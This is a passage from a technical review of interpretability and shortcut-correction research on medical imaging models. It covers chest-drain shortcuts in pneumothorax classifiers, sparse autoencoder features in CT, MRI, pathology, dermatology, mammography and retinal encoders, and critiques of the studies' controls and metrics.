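Kina and Petersen propose a remedy that doesn't require finding a drain direction. They treat the shortcut as a calibration problem. In their training data, pneumothorax is much more common among patients with drains, so a classifier trained in the ordinary way learns to start from a high probability for anyone with a drain and a low one for everyone else, then adjusts for what else it detects. These starting probabilities fit the training set but not a population in which drains and disease are unrelated.

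A standard formula corrects for this. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. If a patient has the score *r* in a group with prevalence *p*, the corrected score *r*′ at a common prevalence *q* follows from

$$\frac{r'}{1-r'} = \frac{r}{1-r} \cdot \frac{q\,(1-p)}{p\,(1-q)}$$

Suppose that 75% of patients with drains and 25% of those without have a pneumothorax, and that we adjust the scores in both groups to a common prevalence of 50%. For a patient with a drain, a score of 0.6 drops to 0.33, because 0.6 is low for that group. For a patient without one, a score of 0.4 rises to 0.67. The two patients switch order, although the classifier and its activations haven't changed.

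Kina and Petersen fit a separate correction curve for each group on validation films, weighted so that both groups have the same prevalence. They tested the correction on the DenseNet and on two frozen encoders, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, each with a small trained network on top. The table shows the AUROC on CheXpert before and after the correction, averaged over ten training runs.

| Model | Drain and disease agree | Drain and disease disagree |
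|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.995, then 0.73 | 0.23, then 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP, frozen | 0.89, then 0.76 | 0.57, then 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight, frozen | 0.90, then 0.73 | 0.64, then 0.89 |

The DenseNet no longer scores near-perfectly on the easy films and now performs equally well on both kinds. Kina and Petersen conclude that the network's representation had kept evidence of the disease and that the problem was in the final classification step. This agrees with the results of Fel and colleagues, who repaired a readout without changing the encoder.

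The correction seems to have gone too far with the frozen encoders. Their corrected AUROC is higher on films where drain and disease disagree than on films where the two agree, which suggests that they now give higher scores to patients without drains. A model that scored every patient without a drain above every patient with one would reach an AUROC of 1.0 on the disagreeing films and 0 on the others. Kina and Petersen therefore judge methods by the harmonic mean of the two AUROCs, which is low if either one is low. By that measure, the DenseNet improved from 0.37 to 0.73.

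The correction applies the same rising curve to the scores of all patients without drains, so it doesn't change how the classifier ranks them. A hospital looking for untreated pneumothoraces among these patients would get more alarms at a given threshold, but the classifier would be no better at separating patients who have one from those who don't. The correction also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. A probe can read drains well from RAD-DINO's embedding, so a drain detector could provide this information, but its mistakes would carry over into the diagnosis.

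Kina and Petersen's other method is applied during training, which avoids that requirement. It penalises differences in average score between patients with and without drains who have the same diagnosis. On MedImageInsight it reached a harmonic mean of 0.83, the best result on CheXpert in the study.

Changing the training can also overcorrect. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent build a pneumothorax classifier from a clinician's request that it not depend on drains. The partial correlation measuring reliance on drains fell from 0.53 to 0.07, and the AUROC on films without drains rose in every patient group tested. The share of false alarms on films with drains fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains played no role. But the finished classifier detected 68% of pneumothoraces on films without a drain and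 only 55% on films with one. The agent wrote in its instructions for users that the classifier hasn't been validated for patients who already have a drain.

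## CT, MRI, microscope slides and skin images

Other kinds of medical image also contain details that, like chest drains, are not themselves signs of disease. Photographs of skin lesions often include a ruler or a plaster, and microscope slides have folds, ink marks and colours that depend on the scanner. Researchers have found features or neurons that respond to all of these, and to organs and types of cell. There is less evidence for disease features, partly because the largest study of CT and MRI used a dataset that excludes pathological cases.

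### Ten features for a CT or MRI slice

A CT or MRI scan is a stack of cross-sectional images called slices. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) computed embeddings of 909,873 slices from 1,228 CT and 616 MRI scans. They used two frozen encoders, the biomedical model BiomedParse and the general-purpose model DINOv3. For each encoder, they trained 32 Matryoshka SAEs, the nested design that Bouzid and colleagues tried on MAIRA-2.

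The researchers then used the features to predict anatomical labels, with scans from three institutions held back for testing. The full embeddings gave an AUROC of 0.907 for BiomedParse and 0.912 for DINOv3. Ten features kept 87.8% and 82.4% of those scores, or AUROCs of about 0.80 and 0.75.

These percentages understate the loss, because guessing scores 0.5, which is 55% of 0.907. Ten features keep about 73% of the improvement over guessing that BiomedParse achieves with 1,536 numbers, and 61% of the improvement that DINOv3 achieves with 1,024. That is still a lot for ten numbers, but anatomical labels are easy to predict from one another, since a slice that shows the brain won't show the liver.

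### A control with random weights

Most studies report how well a dictionary rebuilds the activations. The usual measure is R², the share of variance explained:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. Wesp and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a version of BiomedParse with random weights, to check whether a high R² implies meaningful features. The ranges in the table cover the 32 dictionaries for each encoder.

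| | BiomedParse | DINOv3 | Untrained BiomedParse |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.890–0.941 | 0.649–0.841 | 0.587–0.915 |
| AUROC for anatomy, from the features | up to about 0.82 | up to about 0.85 | 0.606–0.651 |
| Monosemanticity score | 0.036–0.394 | 0.356–0.714 | 0.038–0.202 |

The best dictionary for the untrained network scored 0.915 on reconstruction, higher than any dictionary for DINOv3, but none scored above 0.651 on predicting anatomy. An untrained network still gives similar outputs for similar images, and many slices look alike, so a few directions can account for most of the variation. Those directions might represent little more than overall brightness or the size of the body's outline.

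SAE-Rad and MedSAE explain high shares of the variance in activations (84.3% and 98%), but a dictionary of meaningless features could also rebuild the activations well. These figures therefore don't establish that the features are meaningful, and neither study reports the same figure for an untrained encoder for comparison.

### Why the general-purpose model scored higher

The monosemanticity score in the table measures whether the ten slices that activate a feature most show the same organs. It multiplies two numbers:

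$$M = C \times S, \qquad S = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log 121}$$

Coherence *C* is the number of organs two slices share divided by the number that appear in either, averaged over pairs of slices. There are 121 organ labels, and *H*(*p*) is the entropy of the organ counts over the ten slices, so specificity *S* is high when the slices contain few organs. Each dictionary's score is the average *M* of its ten best features.

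DINOv3's dictionaries scored far higher than BiomedParse's, although BiomedParse is the medical model. Wesp and colleagues conclude that a rich representation matters more for interpretability than training in the relevant field. The untrained network scored below DINOv3 throughout, but its range of scores overlapped with BiomedParse's, so only the better BiomedParse dictionaries clearly beat it.

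The score *M* depends, oddly, on how many organs the slices show. It is 0.86 if ten slices all show the same two organs, but 0.52 if they all show the same ten. A feature that responded to every MRI slice and no CT slice would also score badly because the organs would vary, even though it represents a single concept.

A more serious problem is that the ten slices can come from the same patient. The average scan supplied 493 slices, and neighbouring slices show nearly the same organs, so a feature that is active on one stretch of one scan will score well whatever it responds to. The researchers compared coherence with that of randomly chosen slices, but those come from many patients, so they don't control for this. In the deepest level of the dictionary chosen for DINOv3, the median feature is active on only 152 slices, which could all come from one scan, compared with about 1,200 for BiomedParse.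 Some of DINOv3's lead could therefore come from features that respond to individual patients. Allowing only one slice per patient among the ten would show how much of the lead this explains.

### Picking the right name out of five

Wesp and colleagues also used MedGemma, the medical vision-language model, to name the 100 features with the highest *M* in the dictionary they chose for each encoder. For each feature, MedGemma was given five varied images, along with the type of scan, the anatomy and the patient's demographic data. In a separate run, it was given the same five images and ranked five candidate names. It ranked the right name first for 70 of BiomedParse's features and 83 of DINOv3's, compared with the 20 expected from guessing.

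The names describe the type of scan, the imaging plane, anatomy and demographics. The dataset has no pathological cases, so the names are not evidence about disease.

The test is also easier than the detection test. The judge saw the same images that the name was based on and never had to separate active images from inactive ones. The wrong names came from other features chosen at random, so a name about the brain would be easy to rule out for images of the pelvis. The untrained network would have been a useful comparison here too, but the researchers left it out because its features lacked semantic structure. Some of those features might still have passed, since five slices of a knee can be named "knee" whichever network grouped them.

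In a single demonstration of text search, a language model chose features to match a request for abdominal CT slices from an elderly patient. DINOv3's features retrieved abdominal CT, while BiomedParse's retrieved chest images.

### Medical terms for features of abdominal CT

*MedConcept* includes disease. It uses Merlin, an encoder that turns a whole CT volume into one vector and places images and text in a shared space. The researchers trained one dictionary on 25,494 scans from MerlinPlus and another on 9,262 scans from AbdomenAtlas 3.0.

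The candidate names for the features were anatomical and disease terms from the Unified Medical Language System, a large public vocabulary, plus synonyms generated by ChatGPT. Each feature received the term whose text embedding had the highest cosine similarity to the feature's decoder direction.

The team made the dictionary the same size as the vocabulary so that each feature would match exactly one term. Each feature does get one term, but two features can get the same one, and some terms may go unused. The names also depend on how well Merlin aligns images with text. Renzulli and colleagues found they needed to subtract the average image and text vectors from MedCLIP's embeddings, because image and text embeddings can be misaligned. *MedConcept* describes no such correction, though it lists misalignment among its limitations.

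MedGemma compared the names of each scan's most active features with the patient's written report and classed each name as aligned, unaligned or uncertain. Among the top 25 names per scan, the median share of aligned names on MerlinPlus was about 30–35%, or roughly eight names. On AbdomenAtlas, the median was below 10%, or at most two names, and more than 80% of names were unaligned.

These scores are low, but an unaligned name isn't necessarily wrong, because radiologists leave many normal and minor findings out of their reports. The researchers suspect that sparser reports explain much of the gap between the collections. Judging by the name MerlinPlus, Merlin may also have seen many of that collection's scans in training.

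It is harder to say what counts as a good score, because terms for the liver and bile ducts would fit the report of almost any abdominal scan. Even names for another patient's features might often count as aligned. Scoring each scan's names against a different patient's report would give the missing baseline. The researchers instead varied the randomness of MedGemma's answers and found that the scores hardly changed. This shows that the judge is consistent, but it doesn't show that its scores are accurate.

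In the scans with the best scores, the active names included ascites (fluid in the abdomen), congestion, and terms for the liver, blood vessels and mesentery. Scans with middling scores had more names for procedures and rare findings, and those with the lowest scores had vague descriptions such as "patchy" and "hyperdense". None of the groups the study describes concerns devices. Ascites is the closest counterpart to a pleural effusion, but the study reports no separate figure for how well the ascites feature matches the scans that show ascites.

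### Cell types on microscope slides

Pathologists look at thin slices of stained tissue under a microscope. Concepts are easier to count on these slides than on a radiograph, because a small patch of a slide can contain dozens of cells of a known type. Le, Shen and colleagues (2024) used this when they built one of the earliest dictionaries for a medical image model, described in *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders*.

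Researchers trained 3,072 features on the class token of PLUTO, an encoder from the company PathAI, using 1.1 million tissue patches. Another program counted five types of cell on separate test slides, and the researchers looked for the feature that correlated best with each count. Those correlations were 0.70 for plasma cells, 0.63 for lymphocytes, 0.38 for macrophages, 0.37 for cancer cells and 0.21 for fibroblasts.

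The plasma-cell feature is among the best-supported features in any medical imaging model. Its correlation with each of the other cell types was below 0.1, whereas PLUTO's best raw dimension correlated at only 0.29 with plasma cells and also tracked other types. An entropy measure, which Renzulli and colleagues later adapted for MedCLIP, converts the spread of correlations across the five cell types into an effective number of types. This number was 2.6 for the feature and 4.5 for the raw dimension. A dictionary trained on different slides contained a nearly identical feature (correlation 0.96). The feature also tracked plasma cells on slides of two other kinds of cancer.

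A dictionary with 3,072 entries is more likely to contain a good match by chance than an embedding with 384 dimensions. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) raises this problem for comparisons between encoders and sorts each encoder's features into the same number of groups. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 0.70 and 0.29, but it could affect the result for fibroblasts, where even the best feature is weak.

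Le and colleagues also trained dictionaries on each of PLUTO's 12 layers. Features in the first six layers mainly followed colour. A feature for plasma cells appeared only at layer 10, and earlier layers seemed to represent something that plasma cells share with lymphocytes, such as dark nuclei. By the last layer, features for cell types were about equally active on slides from different scanners.

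Other features represented artefacts, including blur, tissue folds, marker ink and leftover brown stain. One cluster of features combined ink and stain with carbon-filled macrophages, which also look dark but are part of the patient's tissue.

As a control, the team trained a dictionary on a similar encoder that had learned from ordinary photographs, and the dictionary's features correlated poorly with every cell count. This may not contradict the DINOv3 result on CT and MRI, because the photographic encoder here was older and smaller, and counting plasma cells requires much finer distinctions than recognising a body part. A general model could well separate a knee from a skull without having any feature for a plasma cell.

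### Switching off features in pathology models

Later studies also changed the features. In *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary called PICASSO on more than 120 million patches from 32 types of cancer. It represents each patch with 30 active features, and about 10,000 features are active on more than 0.1% of patches.

The team used it to examine a classifier that detects breast cancer in lymph nodes. They ranked the features by their estimated influence on the prediction and switched them off in that order for 1,000 patches classified as tumour. Switching off the top five changed the prediction to "normal" for more than 80% of the patches. The most influential feature was active on large cancer cells with enlarged nuclei, so this classifier seems to rely on the tumour itself.

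Removing the five features changed the downstream prediction, which is stronger evidence that the model uses them than any available for a disease feature in a chest X-ray encoder. But five features are a sixth of those active on a patch, and removing that many may disturb the classifier. The researchers compared the result with switching off features in random order. If they drew at random from the whole dictionary, most of the features removed would already have been inactive, so a fairer control would remove five other active features of similar strength.

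Some pathology samples also allow a check that X-rays do not, because researchers can measure gene activity at thousands of small spots and compare it with a feature's strength at the same spots. The cancer-cell feature had a correlation of 0.49 with PIGR, a gene active in epithelial tissue, which fits the feature's description. PIGR was the best match among all the genes, and the 18,582 spots came from only four patients, so the correlation may differ in other samples.

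PICASSO also has five features for tissue folds, and the team could remove the folds' signal from the embeddings by setting all five to zero. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) measured how a similar correction affects prediction. They had paired images of the same prostate tissue, prepared and scanned under two protocols, so any systematic difference between the images had to be technical. They trained a linear classifier on a dictionary's features to tell the protocols apart, removed the features with the highest weights, and used the rest to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. The table gives the average AUROC.

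| Input to the relapse classifier | Two protocols used for the dictionary | Four other protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 0.684 | 0.614 |
| All 3,840 features | 0.693 | 0.609 |
| 256 features removed | 0.696 | 0.610 |
| 3,500 features removed | 0.692 | 0.622 |

The gains are tiny, and on thin tissue sections, one of the four other protocols, every version that used features did worse than the original embedding. Surprisingly, the classifier did almost as well after the team removed 3,500 of its 3,840 inputs. Witte and colleagues attribute the improvement on the other protocols to removing technical information. But a classifier with 340 inputs is also less prone to overfitting, and the study doesn't report relapse predictions after removing 3,500 features at random.

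### Rulers and plasters in a melanoma classifier

Renzulli and colleagues cite *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) as having used sparse autoencoders to debug melanoma classifiers. The study actually examined the ordinary neurons of a VGG-16, a convolutional network. Its results are still relevant because they show how much a researcher can do without a dictionary of learned features.

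The network had learned from a public dataset to distinguish melanoma from other skin lesions. For each neuron, the team collected the image regions that activated it most and passed them through a CLIP model trained on skin lesions. They compared the average embedding with written descriptions of genuine signs and known artefacts. Some neurons matched signs that dermatologists use, such as a blue-white veil over the lesion. Others matched a measuring scale, a blue plaster or reddened skin.

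Estimates of each neuron's contribution to the output suggested that the network used these artefacts. Plasters and red skin counted strongly towards "not melanoma", and the measuring scale counted slightly more towards melanoma. This may be because doctors are more likely to measure a lesion that worries them.

To reduce the network's reliance on artefacts, Dreyer and colleagues removed 40 of the 512 neurons in its second-to-last layer. Separately, they retrained the network after discarding images with artefacts and pasting artificial artefacts onto others at random. Both methods slightly improved accuracy on clean images, with melanoma accuracy rising from 71.4% to 72.8%. The researchers then tested the reliance directly by adding rulers, plasters or a red tint to clean test images.

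Without the 40 neurons, a red tint still lowered accuracy on the non-melanoma images by more than 20%, and only retraining helped much. The neurons named after an artefact evidently held only part of what the network had learned about it. Fel and colleagues similarly found that, for chest drains, penalising eight directions worked better than penalising one.

### Mammograms and retinal photographs

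*Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) trained a dictionary on Mammo-CLIP, an encoder for mammograms, and looked for features of masses and suspicious calcifications (small calcium deposits). The dictionary has 16,384 features and describes each location in the image separately. The dataset includes boxes drawn around these findings, so Nakka could test where in an image a feature was active, as well as whether it was active.

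For each finding, Nakka took the ten features with the highest average activation on positive images. Nakka measured how well they located the finding by average precision, which is 1 if a feature's active regions always match the boxes and 0 if they never do. When Mammo-CLIP was fine-tuned for the finding, the best feature scored 0.28 for calcifications and 0.32 for masses. Without fine-tuning, no feature scored above 0.09. Part of that difference may come from the dictionary, which Nakka trained only on the model fine-tuned for calcifications and then reused for the other models.

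According to the paper's text, the calcification features align well with the boxes and the mass features align poorly. But the paper's scores indicate the opposite, since the top four mass features all score about 0.3 and only two of the ten calcification features come close.

Keeping about ten features for each class and deleting the rest nearly restored the classifier's original AUROC in several cases, and removing more than ten made it drop sharply. A few features therefore strongly affect the prediction, but some may not represent the finding. Ranking by average activation also selects features that are active on every image. One of the top features for calcification responded to the background and was about as active on images without calcifications. Ranking by the difference in average activation between positive and negative images would have excluded it.

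Some diseases vary by degree, and a model may represent them as separate stages or as a scale. *Exploring the Latent Structure of AMD Severity Using Retinal Foundation Models* (Fineschi, Panic and colleagues, 2026) examines how the retinal encoder RET-CLIP represents age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The study used 3,931 pairs of photographs, graded from 0 (healthy) to 5 (most severe).

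The embeddings formed a continuum, with an average cosine distance of 0.005 between grades 0 and 1 and 0.127 between grades 0 and 5. Classifiers trained on the frozen embeddings separated healthy from diseased patients with a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the classes) of 0.844. Balanced accuracy fell to 0.446 for all six grades, where guessing would give 0.167. How strongly a feature for this disease activates might therefore be more useful than whether it activates at all.

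Fineschi and colleagues examined the raw dimensions that most influenced the classifiers, without training a dictionary. These dimensions correlated with drusen (yellow deposits under the retina), changes in pigment and late-stage lesions. All three signs become more common as the disease progresses, so a dimension that followed only overall severity would correlate with each. Comparing eyes of the same grade with and without drusen would show whether any dimension represents the drusen themselves.
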